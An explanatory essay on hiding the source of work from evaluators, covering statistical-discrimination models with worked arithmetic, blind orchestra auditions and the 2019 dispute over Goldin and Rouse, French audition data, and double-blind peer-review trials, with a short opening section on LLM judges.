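# Hiding who made the work from those who judge it: human evaluators and AI judges

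## How knowing the source can change a judgment

Blinding means hiding from an evaluator who or what produced the work. Some orchestras audition candidates behind a screen. Many journals remove authors' names from manuscripts before sending them to referees, and some employers remove names from job applications. Developers who use AI models to grade the output of other AI models must now decide whether to tell the grader which model wrote what.

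In named review, the evaluator learns the source along with the work. Single-blind peer review, in which researchers assess one another's papers before publication, is a form of named review despite its name, because the reviewers see the authors' names even though the authors do not learn who reviewed them. In double-blind review neither side sees the other's names, and triple-blind review also hides both from the editor who makes the decision. NISO's *Standard Terminology for Peer Review* (2023), an American national standard, replaces "blind" with "anonymized" because of concerns that the older word is ableist. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne and the psychologist Jared Celniker keep "blind". In *No Peeking*, they point out that evaluators sometimes need shielding from things other than names, such as a study's results while they are still judging its methods.

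### What an AI judge does

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on a large amount of text, that produces text in response to text. An LLM judge is an LLM used to evaluate answers. The developer sends it the original question, one or more answers and some instructions, and it returns a verdict, often with written reasons. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, sort LLM judging into three formats: scoring a single answer, choosing between two, and ranking a longer list. The developer can also provide a rubric (a list of criteria) or a reference answer for comparison.

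*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes sample instructions for AI judges. For scoring, the judge rates one response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. For pairwise choice, it picks the better of "Response A" and "Response B". Neither template has a slot for the name of the model that wrote the answer, so by default the judge isn't told the source. The developer can name the source by adding a source label, a statement of who produced the text, which may be true or false.

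Asking a judge to disregard names is a weaker measure than removing them. The pairwise prompt in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), for example, includes the line "Do not favor certain names of the assistants." Ballantyne and Celniker argue that good motives are not enough to keep irrelevant information from biasing human reviewers, and that withholding the information is safer. Whether the same holds for LLM judges would need to be tested.

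How well the judge reads the work also matters, as the arithmetic below shows. Chen and colleagues tested AI judges on long documents, averaging more than 9,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). On pairs of creative-writing samples, where guessing would be right about half the time, GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts on 51% of pairs, GPT-5.2 on 53%, and Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode on, on 64%. Stronger models have come out since. Extra information helped a lot on some tasks. When GPT-4o-mini was given a reference answer, its accuracy at checking whether a long chain of reasoning had reached the right result rose from 40% to 80%.

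### Four ways a name can move a verdict

Suppose a reviewer scores the same text twice, once under each of two names, and the scores differ. In *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?* (2025), the economist Haruka Uchida starts from this thought experiment, splits the difference into four parts, and estimates the size of each at a neuroscience conference. Blinding removes all four at once, so its effect on the quality of what gets chosen is hard to predict.

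The most familiar way a source changes a judgment is that the evaluator likes or dislikes it. Economists call this taste-based discrimination, after work by Gary Becker in the 1950s. The evaluator accepts a worse candidate, or turns down a better one, because of who the candidate is. Blinding should improve the choice here, since the name gives no information about the work. (For an LLM judge, "liking" is only shorthand for a score that changes with the label when no fact about quality explains the change.) Researchers can rarely observe dislike directly. Uchida places it in a residual, the part of the gap that beliefs about quality and the other measured aims don't explain, so the residual also includes the effects of anything the study failed to measure.

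A name can also help a reviewer judge quality correctly. If one laboratory's papers really are better on average, and the reviewer has only a two-page summary, the laboratory's name is evidence of quality. This is called accurate statistical discrimination, which means using group membership as a correct clue to quality that the work itself shows only imperfectly. Blinding should make the choice worse in this case, because it removes accurate, useful information. Some people will still want blinding because they think a strong candidate from a weaker group should not be marked down for the group's average, but that is an argument about fairness, and acting on it makes the judgments less accurate.

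The inference may also be wrong, because the reviewer believes in a gap that does not exist or overestimates a small one. Blinding should then improve the choice, provided the error is big enough. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, trace such errors to two sources. One is stereotyping, in which people exaggerate whatever distinguishes a group. For example, they conclude that most Floridians are old because Florida has more old people than other states. The other is lack of information. An employer may know the average productivity of two groups in the population but not know that only the strongest members of one group apply.

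Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, thought such mistakes would not last, because an employer who overrates one group overpays it and loses business to competitors with better judgment. Bohren and colleagues answer that many decisions bring little or no feedback, and that an employer who rarely hires from a group is unlikely to find out that it misjudged them. Peer review seems closer to the situation Bohren and colleagues describe than to a competitive market, because a referee who rejects a good paper loses no money and may never learn what became of the paper.

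Mistaken belief and dislike are also very hard for researchers to tell apart. If two groups perform equally well and evaluators still favour one, a researcher who assumes that evaluators hold correct beliefs will attribute the whole gap to prejudice. Bohren and colleagues reviewed papers on discrimination published in ten economics journals from 1990 to 2018 and found that fewer than 7% allowed for mistaken beliefs in their analysis. The confusion matters little when deciding whether to blind, since blinding should help in either case. It matters more when considering alternatives to blinding, because accurate figures about the two groups might correct a mistaken belief but would do nothing about dislike.

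Fourth, knowing the source lets evaluators pursue aims other than quality, which Uchida calls alternative objectives. A conference reviewer may prefer a doctoral student's paper because the student would gain more from the invitation, or a well-known speaker's because the talk will probably be better. Blinding should improve the choice if the organisers want only the best papers, but it gets in the way if they share the reviewer's other aims. Whether it helps therefore depends on the evaluator's job. Ballantyne and Celniker make the general point that the same fact can be irrelevant to one task and necessary for another. They suggest that reviewers first judge the work without names, and that editors see the names only when choosing among papers that have already passed.

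### The arithmetic of a correct inference

The standard model of the correct inference goes back to a 1972 article by the economist Edmund Phelps. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, describe it for an employer judging job applicants, and it applies directly to a reviewer judging papers.

Quality within a group follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean m and variance t, the variance being a measure of spread. The evaluator cannot see quality itself. What the evaluator sees is a signal, equal to quality plus random noise of variance v. An evaluator who knows the group's mean and both variances should then estimate quality as

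estimate = (t × signal + v × m) / (t + v)

This is a weighted average of what the evaluator saw and what is typical of the group. The weight on the signal is t/(t + v), which Aigner and Cain identify with a test's reliability in test score theory. The noisier the signal, the more it pulls the estimate towards the group mean, which has almost no effect when the signal is nearly noiseless.

Suppose two groups of authors write papers with mean quality 6 and 5, and the variance of quality within each group and the variance of the reviewer's error are both 1. The reviewer's reading of a paper, the signal, is 6. If the name places the author in the higher group, the estimate of the paper's quality is (6 + 6)/2 = 6.0. If it places the author in the lower group, the estimate is (6 + 5)/2 = 5.5. The name changes the estimate by half a point, though the text and the reviewer's reading of it are the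 same.

A blinded reviewer who knows that the two groups are equally common can still use a signal of 6 as a clue to the author's group. Signals in each group spread around that group's mean with variance t + v = 2, so a 6 is about 0.78 times as likely to come from the lower group as from the higher one. The author therefore has about a 56% chance of being in the higher group, and the blind estimate is 0.56 × 6.0 + 0.44 × 5.5, or about 5.78. Compared with an estimate made knowing the group, blinding lowers a higher-group author's estimate by 0.22 and raises a lower-group author's by 0.28.

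The gap between the two named estimates is always v/(t + v) times the difference between the group means, so it shrinks as the signal gets cleaner. With everything else as before:

| Noise variance v | Estimate, higher group named | Estimate, lower group named | Blind estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6.00 | 5.10 | 5.56 |
| 1 | 6.00 | 5.50 | 5.78 |
| 0.1 | 6.00 | 5.91 | 5.96 |

A reviewer with a two-page summary is somewhere near the top of the table, and one who has checked every proof is near the bottom. Similarly, an LLM judge is nearer the top without a reference answer than with one. When judges have better evidence about the work, they lose less useful information by not knowing the author. There is also less bias for blinding to correct, at least where the name affects judgments through beliefs about quality. Better evidence does not reduce the effect of dislike in this way, because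 someone who wants to reject an author can do so however well they understand the paper.

The model can also be used to work out how wrong a reviewer's belief must be before blinding reduces error. Error here is the squared distance between estimate and true quality, averaged over many papers, with both variances set to 1. If the groups really do average 6 and 5, as the reviewer believes, named review has an error of 0.50 and blind review about 0.56. If both groups in fact average 5.5 but the reviewer still believes in 6 and 5, named review has an error of 0.56 and blind review about 0.51. The errors are equal when the true gap, centred on 5.5, is a little under half the gap the reviewer believes in. A reviewer can therefore believe a real difference is twice its true size and still do better with the name, but one who exaggerates it much more than that does better blind.

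A name can convey more than a group's mean. Fang and Moro describe a second case from Phelps, in which two groups have the same average quality but the signal is noisier for one of them. Let both means be 5 and t be 1, with v at 1 for one group and 3 for the other. A signal of 7 then gives an estimate of 6.0 in the first group and 5.5 in the second, while a signal of 3 gives 4.0 and 4.5. The group with the noisier signal therefore gets lower estimates when the signal is high and higher estimates when it is low. Aigner and Cain thought this the more plausible direction for real tests, and noted that the Scholastic Aptitude Test, used in American college admissions, had proved a less reliable guide to the college grades of black students than of white ones.

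### Effects on the people under judgment

All of this treats quality as fixed before anyone evaluates it, but people respond to how others judge them. Fang and Moro describe a model by Shelly Lundberg and Richard Startz in which workers decide how much to invest in their skills. If employers read one group's signals poorly, extra skill earns its members less, so they rationally invest less and end up with lower average pay than the other group, even though both groups began with the same abilities. The employers' inferences are accurate throughout, but they help create the difference in skill that the employers detect.

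Taylor and Yildirim (2011), in *Subjective Performance and the Value of Blind Evaluation*, similarly conclude that an evaluator reviewing projects may be better off choosing not to know an agent's ability, even when the information is accurate and she would use it correctly. Their evaluator cannot commit in advance to a standard for accepting projects. When she can see the agent's ability, her standard varies with it more steeply than one that balances choosing good projects against giving people reason to produce them. The result applies only where the people being judged will respond to the standard, which is more likely in grant review than in a one-off comparison of two finished texts.

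### What to ask of each case

Whether blinding helped in a given orchestra, journal or AI experiment therefore depends on facts that differ from one to the next.

1. What did the procedure hide? Taking a name off a page may leave the university, the employer or the reference list in place, and each of those can carry its own information about the author.
2. What leaked? An identity leak is any route by which a blinded evaluator learns or infers the source, whether from the subject, the style or a draft already online. If most evaluators can guess, a finding that blinding changed nothing says little about how they would act if they really did not know.
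3. What useful information did the evaluator lose? This may be a true difference between groups, as in the formula, or a source's own record of past work, which is usable only by someone who knows whose work it is.

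## Orchestra auditions behind a screen

American orchestras adopted the screen to stop conductors from giving jobs to people they already knew. Into the 1960s, the chief conductor largely picked the players. Most contenders were male students of a few teachers, according to *Orchestrating Impartiality* (Goldin and Rouse, 2000). During the 1970s and 1980s, most major orchestras opened up the process by advertising vacancies in the union papers and putting players on the audition committee. Advertising could bring in more than 100 applicants, where fewer than 20 had been usual. But committee members could still recognise a favourite by sight or from a résumé.

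In *Orchestrating Even More Impartiality*, Fang and O'Flaherty (2020) describe the screen as part of a longer fight by players and their unions to take control of hiring and firing away from the director. The Boston Symphony adopted screens in 1952, for unknown reasons, and most of the other leading orchestras followed between the early 1970s and the late 1980s. The Cleveland Orchestra still had no blind round in 2000.

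The reform was aimed at favouritism, but women also had reason to care about it. Until about 1980, none of the five highest-ranked American orchestras was more than 12% female. Goldin and Rouse collected remarks by well-known conductors, including one credited to Zubin Mehta, who led the Los Angeles and then the New York Philharmonic: "I just don't think women should be in an orchestra." His views may have changed, since about 45% of the musicians New York hired under him were women. By the late 1990s, women made up 35% of the New York Philharmonic, which for decades had usually had no women at all. Goldin and Rouse wanted to know how much of that rise came from the screen.

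### How an audition runs

A vacancy usually leads to three rounds of live playing. The preliminary round eliminates unqualified candidates, and the committee may advance as many or as few as it likes. The semi-final, which many orchestras added only in the 1980s, identifies the players the committee would be willing to hire. The music director joins for the final, which normally produces a winner. Fang and O'Flaherty report that at one Metropolitan Opera audition for a single job in 2014, 67 people played in the preliminary, 15 in the semi-final and 2 in the final.

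In a blind round, the candidate plays behind a heavy cloth or something like a large room divider. Each candidate has a number, and only the personnel manager knows which name goes with it. The sound of heels can reveal a player's sex, so some orchestras roll out a carpet. Elsewhere, the manager may ask a woman to take off her shoes and make the sound of footsteps himself.

Jurors might still recognize a player by ear, but they have much less to go on than a referee with a whole paper and its reference list, because candidates all play the same short excerpts and get five to ten minutes. The musicians and managers whom Goldin and Rouse interviewed said that recognition was impossible for the vast majority of candidates, and that jurors who guessed were usually wrong. These interviewees were insiders, and no one tested their claims by asking juries to name the players.

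The larger gap is that the screen covers only part of the hiring process. Many orchestras use résumés and tapes to choose whom to hear, and after the final they may try the winner out in rehearsals and concerts. The screen also usually comes down for the final. In the records that Goldin and Rouse gathered, 84% of preliminaries and 78% of semi-finals were blind, but only 17% of finals were.

### The same player with and without a screen

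Those records came from eight major orchestras, covered the late 1950s to 1995, and listed who played in each round and who advanced. After dropping incomplete auditions and rounds with no women, Goldin and Rouse had 7,065 people in 588 rounds. Counting each musician once for every round they played gave 14,121 person-rounds. Goldin and Rouse worked out each player's sex mainly from first names.

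In the raw data, women did worse relative to men behind the screen. The share of women who won the job was 2.2 percentage points below the share of men in completely blind auditions and 0.6 points above it in other auditions. The pattern was the same in every kind of round. Goldin and Rouse attribute it to blind auditions attracting more women, including more weak players, which lowered the women's average.

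To get around this, they compared musicians with themselves. About a quarter of the players entered more than one audition, and some played the same kind of round both with and without a screen. The table gives the share of these musicians who advanced and the number of performances each share is based on.

| Round | Women, screen | Women, no screen | Men, screen | Men, no screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
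| Preliminary, no semi-final to follow | 28.6% of 112 | 19.3% of 93 | 20.2% of 247 | 22.5% of 187 |
| Preliminary, semi-final to follow | 20.0% of 20 | 13.3% of 15 | 8.3% of 12 | 0% of 8 |
| Semi-final | 38.5% of 65 | 56.8% of 44 | 36.8% of 68 | 29.5% of 44 |
| Final | 23.5% of 17 | 8.7% of 23 | 0% of 12 | 13.3% of 15 |
| Whole audition (won the job) | 2.7% of 445 | 1.7% of 599 | 2.6% of 816 | 2.7% of 1,102 |

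Both of the study's famous numbers come from these comparisons. Goldin and Rouse conclude that the screen raises "by 50 percent" a woman's chance of advancing from certain preliminary rounds. The rate was 28.6% with the screen and 19.3% without it, a 48% increase. They also conclude that the screen raises her chance of winning a final "severalfold". That rate was 23.5% with the screen and 8.7% without it, or 2.7 times as high. But only four of 17 women won blind finals, and two of 23 won the others. If two of the four had lost, the severalfold increase would have nearly vanished. Even if the screen made no difference, a split at least this favourable to blind finals would occur about one time in five.

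Goldin and Rouse then ran regressions with individual fixed effects, which remove whatever stays constant about each musician, including average ability. They also adjusted for the year, the instrument and the number of previous auditions. The screen raised women's chances relative to men's by 11 percentage points in preliminaries with no semi-final to follow, and by 33 points in finals. The standard errors, which measure how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance, were 7 and 18 points. An estimate usually needs to be about twice its standard error to count as statistically significant, and these were 1.7 and 1.8 times theirs.

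Goldin and Rouse call both effects significant, but the tests they report only compare how often women advanced with and without a screen, leaving out men. The difference is significant at the 5% level in the final round (p = 0.042) and narrowly misses that threshold in the preliminary round (p = 0.063).

The regression for finals includes 1,127 person-rounds, but its estimate of the screen's effect is based on only the 67 from musicians who played finals both with and without a screen. The corresponding number is 639 for the preliminaries and 223 for the semi-finals.

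In the semi-final, by contrast, women advanced much less often behind the screen. The regression estimates a loss of 24 points, with a standard error of 13, so the statistical evidence for it is about as strong as for the two gains. When Goldin and Rouse restricted the analysis to people who had auditioned both with and without a screen, the semi-final loss was the only single-round estimate to reach twice its standard error. They found the reversal across periods, instruments and orchestras, so it is hard to dismiss as a quirk of one jury.

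Goldin and Rouse suggest in a footnote that committees were quietly practising affirmative action in the semi-final. A jury that wanted more women in the final could advance those it felt sure of after hearing them in both rounds, but only if it could see who they were. If so, juries were pursuing what Uchida calls alternative objectives, and the screen hindered them. Goldin and Rouse have no direct evidence for this, though, and anyone who accepts the preliminary and final results as real also has to accept that the screen seems to have hurt women in the semi-final.

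### From rounds to jobs

The audition records give little evidence about hiring, which matters more than advancing to the next round. In completely blind auditions, a woman's chance of winning rose by about 1 percentage point relative to a man's, with a standard error of 1.3 points. A 1-point change would be large, since fewer than 3% of candidates win, but Goldin and Rouse say they would need more data to detect it.

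They nevertheless use that one-point estimate to calculate how much the screen changed orchestras. Women were about 10% of new players before 1970 and about 35% later. If each vacancy draws 30 candidates and women go from 20% to 30% of them, a woman's chance of winning must have risen from 1.7% to 3.9%, or 2.2 points, to match those hiring figures. That rise accounts for about two-thirds of the growth in women's share of new jobs, and the larger number of female candidates explains the rest. If the screen accounts for 1 point of the 2.2, it explains about a third of the growth. With the 0.6-point estimate from their fuller regression, it explains about 18%.

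Goldin and Rouse found a result in the same direction in a separate dataset of 1,128 new members of 11 orchestras, whose names they took from concert programmes between 1970 and 1996. They compared each orchestra before and after it adopted a screen. Adoption was associated with a 7.5-point rise in the chance that a new player was a woman, which is 30% of the 25-point increase in women's share of new players. The underlying coefficient is only 1.3 times its standard error. An earlier version of the study, Goldin and Rouse (1997), attributed between 30% and 55% of the increase to the screen, and the published article kept only the lower figure.

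The data offer little evidence of why juries treated women differently. Goldin and Rouse checked one rational motive, that an orchestra might avoid women if they left sooner or took more time off. Women took 0.067 leaves a year and men 0.061, a difference well within chance, and women stayed about as long as men. So accurate statistical discrimination on those grounds looks unlikely, but the records cannot distinguish dislike of women from a mistaken belief about how they play.

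### The dispute of 2019

Many people who cited the study repeated the 50% and left out the caveats. *(Un)conscious Bias in the Astronomical Profession* (2019), for example, describes the 14,121 person-rounds as "more than 14,000 individuals" and applies the gain to preliminary rounds in general. Graph Paper Diaries' *From the Archives* (2019) recounts the backlash. The blogger had written about the caveats in 2017 to modest interest. Then Jonatan Pallesen, a Danish data scientist, published a detailed attack, and the Columbia statistician Andrew Gelman wrote about it in May 2019. The writer Christina Hoff Sommers brought the criticism to the Wall Street Journal that October.

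Pallesen's post, *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination*, starts from the raw rates, which he calls the "exact opposite" of the published claim. He is right about the rates, and Goldin and Rouse say the same in their paper. Their appendix also reports a regression without individual fixed effects in which the screen lowers women's relative chances in preliminaries by 6 points, with a standard error under 3. The raw rates can't isolate the screen's effect, because blind and open auditions took place in different orchestras and years, with different candidates. Pallesen concedes that the mix of applicants might explain the pattern.

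That defence is weaker than its users sometimes suggest. Blind preliminaries drew an average of 40 people, against 26 for open ones. Where no semi-final followed, women were 37% of candidates in blind preliminaries and 33% in open ones. Neither fact shows that the extra women played worse, and Goldin and Rouse admit in a footnote that they were "unable to show this empirically". Fang and O'Flaherty later wrote that the 2000 study established that screens brought in more women, which is a stronger claim than Goldin and Rouse made.

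Pallesen's other main objection concerns the final, the only result with p below 0.05. A researcher who runs eight tests has a good chance of a false positive, so Pallesen multiplies the final's p-value of 0.042 by eight and gets 0.33. Eight is arguably too many, since the tests cover four kinds of round, each estimated with and without extra controls, but multiplying by four still gives 0.17.

Gelman couldn't work out where the 50% came from. Goldin explains in Faye Flam's Japan Times column, *Blind auditions help women succeed* (2019), that it comes from the people who auditioned both ways and applies only to certain stages. The table above supports this. Gelman's broader complaint, quoted in Reason's *Junk science*, was about "making a big deal about point estimates when the standard errors are so large", and Goldin's reply doesn't address it. Sommers made a similar point in passages that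 appear in Independent Women's *Another look at blind auditions and sexism in orchestra hiring* (2019), calling the data inconclusive and saying that readers had noticed only the big claim near the end. The paper's closing paragraphs do give the 50% and the "severalfold" without standard errors, although the caveats are in the paragraph just before.

Flam is also right to reply that noisy data do not prove the absence of an effect. The 95% range around the preliminary estimate runs from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 24, which covers both no effect and a more than doubled pass rate. Goldin and Rouse rest their case on "the weight of the evidence", meaning that most of the estimates are positive and large. But several of these estimates depend on the same few musicians, so together they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The screen probably helped women somewhat in the rounds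 before the jury had formed a view, but the data are too noisy to show how much.

Nobody outside the original team has rerun the audition analysis, because the orchestras supplied the records in confidence. Later researchers have had to use rosters or find audition records elsewhere.

### Asian musicians

Fang and O'Flaherty used orchestra rosters. Goldin and Rouse had listed each orchestra's audition procedures under a code letter, and Fang and O'Flaherty identified eight of the eleven orchestras by writing to their archives. All of the eight except Cleveland had adopted screens. They then used lists of characteristic surnames to identify Asian players from 1931 to 1995. After adjusting for the year and the orchestra, they found that having a screen was associated with about half an extra Asian member per hundred players. This difference is larger than it sounds, because even late in the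 period few orchestras had more than five or six Asian members. Orchestras hired about four times as many Asian musicians with a screen as without one.

These estimates are many times their standard errors, so statistically they are much stronger than the results for women. But an orchestra's membership hardly changes from one year to the next, so 463 yearly observations on eight orchestras hold much less information than 463 independent observations would. The Asian share began to rise around 1985, when most orchestras had recently adopted screens, but also when more Asian musicians with Western classical training were reaching professional age. Adjusting for year accounts for this growing supply of musicians only if the new players spread evenly across cities.

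The rosters also don't record who auditioned. Fang and O'Flaherty argue that the screen would still be partly responsible for a larger pool, because auditions are expensive and musicians who expect unfair treatment don't apply. They imagine an orchestra whose jury would judge everyone fairly, but which has a sign telling women and Asians not to apply. Taking the sign down would change who got hired without changing the jury. This is a reasonable account of why orchestras might want a screen, but it means that their figures measure the effect of the whole policy, and less bias in the jury may explain only part of that effect.

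### New audition records from France

French orchestras also introduced screens to limit the hiring of conductors' former students and acquaintances. In *Orchestrating Equality of Opportunities*, Parodi, Périvier and colleagues (2024) collected data on 322 hiring competitions held by 13 of these orchestras between 2001 and 2021, with 12,521 performances. They suspected that juries associate some instruments with men, such as the trombone, and others with women, such as the flute, and that a single average for women across all instruments would miss this.

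They excluded first rounds, where many candidates fall well short of the standard, and kept only later rounds that followed a blind one, so that an earlier jury's bias would not have affected who was still competing. They then kept one performance per musician at random, which left 1,339 performances. The model compares women with men, with and without a screen, as the share of women among the instrument's players changes. The table gives a woman's odds of passing divided by a man's, calculated from the published coefficients.

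| Women among players of the instrument | Woman's odds relative to a man's, screen | Same, no screen |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 75% | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Without a screen, juries favoured whichever sex more commonly played the instrument. With a screen, the less common sex did better. Parodi and colleagues' explanation is that a girl who sticks with the trombone through years of discouragement is likely to be very good. The interaction between sex, screen and instrument is about 2.6 times its standard error, a stronger result than any Goldin and Rouse found for a single round with the same musicians.

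A screen should therefore help a woman on the trombone and a man on the flute, and for women as a whole the gains and losses can cancel out. American orchestras before the 1980s were so heavily male that most instruments would have counted as men's. That might be why Goldin and Rouse found mainly gains for women, though nobody has tested this on their data.

The French study also has weaknesses. It compares different musicians with and without a screen, on the assumption that openings are too scarce for players to choose auditions by whether they use one. It also treats the blind verdict as the true measure of quality, which is plausible where the jury has only sound to judge, but neither the French nor the American researchers checked how well the hired musicians later played.

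### The argument for taking the screen down

The screen has also drawn criticism for doing too little to reduce racial disparities. In July 2020 Anthony Tommasini, chief classical music critic of the New York Times, argued that orchestras should end blind auditions. Why Evolution Is True's *In view of continuing racial disparities, should orchestras eliminate “blind” auditions?* (2020) reproduces his figures. In a 2014 study, 1.8% of players in top ensembles were Black and 2.5% were Latino. The New York Philharmonic had one Black player in 1969 and one, out of 106 players, in 2020. Tommasini wanted auditions to "take into fuller account artists' backgrounds and experiences". Legal Insurrection's *NY Times Chief Classical Music Critic* quotes that sentence to attack it.

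Tommasini wants juries to pursue a second aim alongside the quality of the playing, and they can't do that without knowing who is playing. His proposal therefore applies even if the screen hides every player's identity. People who think an audition should reward only the sound will reject it, and evidence about pass rates won't settle the disagreement.

A past lawsuit gives some reason for caution about removing the screen. In 1968 Earl Madison, a Black cellist, sued the New York Philharmonic, alleging that its auditions were discriminatory because they had no screen. The orchestra won on permanent jobs but lost on substitutes. A jury that can see candidates can discriminate against Black musicians as well as favour them.

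Most orchestras in Goldin and Rouse's records already dropped the screen for the final, so a music director who wanted to consider background could do so then. If that was still the custom in 2020, removing the screen from the earlier rounds would help only Black and Latino musicians who audition and are eliminated before the final. Neither American study shows how many there are, because Goldin and Rouse could identify only the candidates' sex and Fang and O'Flaherty had no audition records.

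## Peer-review trials that hid authors' names from some reviewers

In the 1950s, the American Sociological Review began asking authors to put their names on a cover page that editors could detach. According to *The changing forms and expectations of peer review*, it was the first journal to do this, and the practice spread to other social sciences and the humanities. The natural sciences mostly kept showing reviewers the names. Smirnova, Romero and Teplitskiy (2023), in *The bias-reducing effect of voluntary anonymization of authors' identities*, cite figures from the publisher Wiley, which showed reviewers the names at 62% of its 1,600 journals and at more than 90% of those in the physical and life sciences.

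The usual case for hiding authors' names starts with the sociologist Robert Merton, who argued in 1968 that famous scientists get too much credit for their work and unknown scientists too little for work that is just as good. He called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew. He and Harriet Zuckerman found that between 1948 and 1956 the Physical Review accepted 91% of papers by physicists in the leading departments and 72% of those from other universities. Snodgrass points out in *Single- Versus Double-Blind Reviewing* that either biased referees or better papers could explain the gap.

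In 1982 the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci tried to separate the two explanations. They took twelve papers that leading psychology journals had published within the previous three years, replaced the authors and their prestigious departments with invented ones, and sent each paper back to the journal that had printed it. Three journals noticed the resubmission. Of the other nine papers, the journals rejected eight, often for "serious methodological flaws." Peters and Ceci didn't resubmit any papers under the original names for comparison, so the changed names may not have caused the rejections. If journals rejected four out of five submissions nearly at random, they would reject at least eight of nine papers more than 40% of the time, whoever wrote them.

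Editors also worried about bias against women and against authors from other countries. At the Modern Language Association, women complained that referees were biased. The association denied it but started hiding names anyway, and acceptances of women's papers rose sharply. In a 2008 survey of more than 3,000 academics, reported in *Decisions, decisions*, 56% preferred double-blind review and 25% preferred single-blind. Largent and Snodgrass (2016), in *Blind Peer Review by Academic Journals*, suggest that researchers' trust in double-blind review may be the best argument for it, whether or not it changes the verdicts.

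Defenders of named review replied that the author's name is useful. For example, a referee who knows the laboratory has less reason to doubt that it can carry out a difficult technique. This is the accurate inference described earlier, and only trials can show whether referees make it accurately.

### Economics papers with and without names

In the mid-1980s the American Economic Review showed its referees the authors' names, and a committee of the American Economic Association worried that this was lowering women's acceptance rates. The editors asked the economist Rebecca Blank to test this. For two years, an editorial assistant took every other paper that arrived, removed the author's name and affiliation from the title page, and checked the first page for anything else that would identify the author. The experiment covered 1,498 papers.

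Blank (1991), in *The Effects of Double-Blind versus Single-Blind Reviewing*, found that referees were more critical of papers without authors' names and that the journal accepted fewer of them. Men's acceptance rate was 15% with names and 11% without. Women's rate was 3.8 points below men's with names and 1 point below without, or roughly 11% and 10%. The gap narrowed because men's rate fell more than women's, but with few papers by women in the sample, the change was not statistically significant. Blank saw little evidence that hiding names would substantially raise women's acceptance rate.

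Hiding authors' names made almost no difference to acceptance rates for authors at the top-ranked universities, or for those at colleges and low-ranked universities. Authors at universities just below the top, and authors outside academia, had lower acceptance rates when referees could not see who they were, by more than seven percentage points in some groups. Snodgrass interprets this as bias towards status in borderline cases, where editors most need good advice.

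That reading fits the near-top universities better than the non-academics, who have no obvious claim to prestige. A recognisable name or employer may instead have reassured referees about papers they were unsure of, while making no difference to their verdicts on the best and worst papers. Blank's data don't show whether that reassurance was justified. The American Economic Association ended double-blind review in 2011, citing its administrative cost, the difficulty of keeping authors anonymous, and the loss of information that referees could use to spot conflicts of interest.

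### Two reviewers with names and two without

Computer scientists publish mainly through conferences, which may receive several hundred papers at once and let reviewers "bid" for those they would like to review. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) ran a trial at a conference on web search and data mining, described in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*. They randomly split the reviewers into two groups of 121. The submitted documents carried no names, and only one group saw authors' names and affiliations in the reviewing software. Every paper went to two reviewers from each group, but 47 of the final 500 papers had only three reviews.

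Tomkins and colleagues stopped the experiment once the scores were in, because they did not want any paper's chances to depend on it. All four reviewers then saw the names and discussed the paper together. The trial therefore measured bids and scores, and can't show how blinding would have affected the final selection.

To measure how names affected scores, the researchers modelled the odds that a reviewer who could see the authors' names would give a paper a positive score. They adjusted for the paper's quality, using the average rating from its two blind reviewers as the measure. An odds multiplier of 2 for a group means that the odds of a positive score are twice as high for its papers as for other papers with the same blind rating. A "famous" author had at least three earlier papers at the conference and at least 100 papers overall. The top companies were Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and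 Facebook.

| Paper has an author who is | Papers | Odds multiplier, positive score (95% range) | Odds multiplier, bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 81 | 1.63 (1.05 to 2.53) | 1.07, not significant |
| At a top-50 university | 135 | 1.58 (1.09 to 2.29) | 1.13 |
| At a top company | 90 | 2.10 (1.31 to 3.35) | 1.17 |
| A woman | 219 | 0.78 (0.55 to 1.11) | 1.05, not significant |

For a paper with a 30% chance of a positive score, multiplying the odds by 1.6 raises that chance to about 41%, and multiplying them by 2.1 raises it to about 47%. The two groups of reviewers gave almost the same average score, so seeing authors' names changed which papers got good scores without making reviewers more generous overall.

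Reviewers who saw authors' names also bid for fewer papers, 19.9 on average compared with 24.9 for blind reviewers, and their bids leaned towards papers from top universities and companies. Since bids help decide who reviews what, a paper from an unknown group may end up with reviewers who are less interested in it.

### Noisy scores and self-selected reviewers

The ratings of two blind reviewers are a poor measure of a paper's quality. In this trial, two blind reviewers' ratings of the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2019) shows that this noise can lead to a false finding of bias in the test.

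The weighted average used earlier to describe a reviewer's inference shows how the regression can find an effect of names even when reviewers ignore them. Suppose again that papers from top universities average 6 and other papers average 5, with a variance of 1 within each group, and that each blind reviewer's error also has a variance of 1. Take one paper from each group, both with an average score of 6 from two blind reviewers. Averaging two scores halves the variance of the error, so the best estimate of true quality is 6.0 for the top-university paper and 5.67 for the other. A reviewer who saw the names but ignored them, and judged both papers perfectly, would on average still score the first a third of a point higher, and the regression would attribute that difference to the name. The conference's actual reviewers agreed less than the reviewers in this example would, so the error could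 be larger.

Stelmakh and colleagues simulated the test with no bias and with blind reviewers whose scores had a correlation of 0.6, well above the real figure. The test is meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time, but under plausible conditions it did so at least half the time. Adding papers made this worse, because a larger sample narrows the margin of error around the wrong estimate. The test also treats each reviewer's scores as independent, although a harsh reviewer is harsh on every paper.

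They also criticise how papers were assigned to reviewers. Reviewers in the named group saw authors' names while bidding for papers. If some lenient reviewers like to read famous people's work, those in the named group can bid for it and often get it, while those in the blind group can't. Famous authors would then get kinder reviews in the named group even if no reviewer changed a score because of a name. Tomkins and colleagues had raised the same caveat. Hiding names during bidding would not completely solve the problem, because software that matches papers to the most similar reviewers can still produce different kinds of pairing in the two groups.

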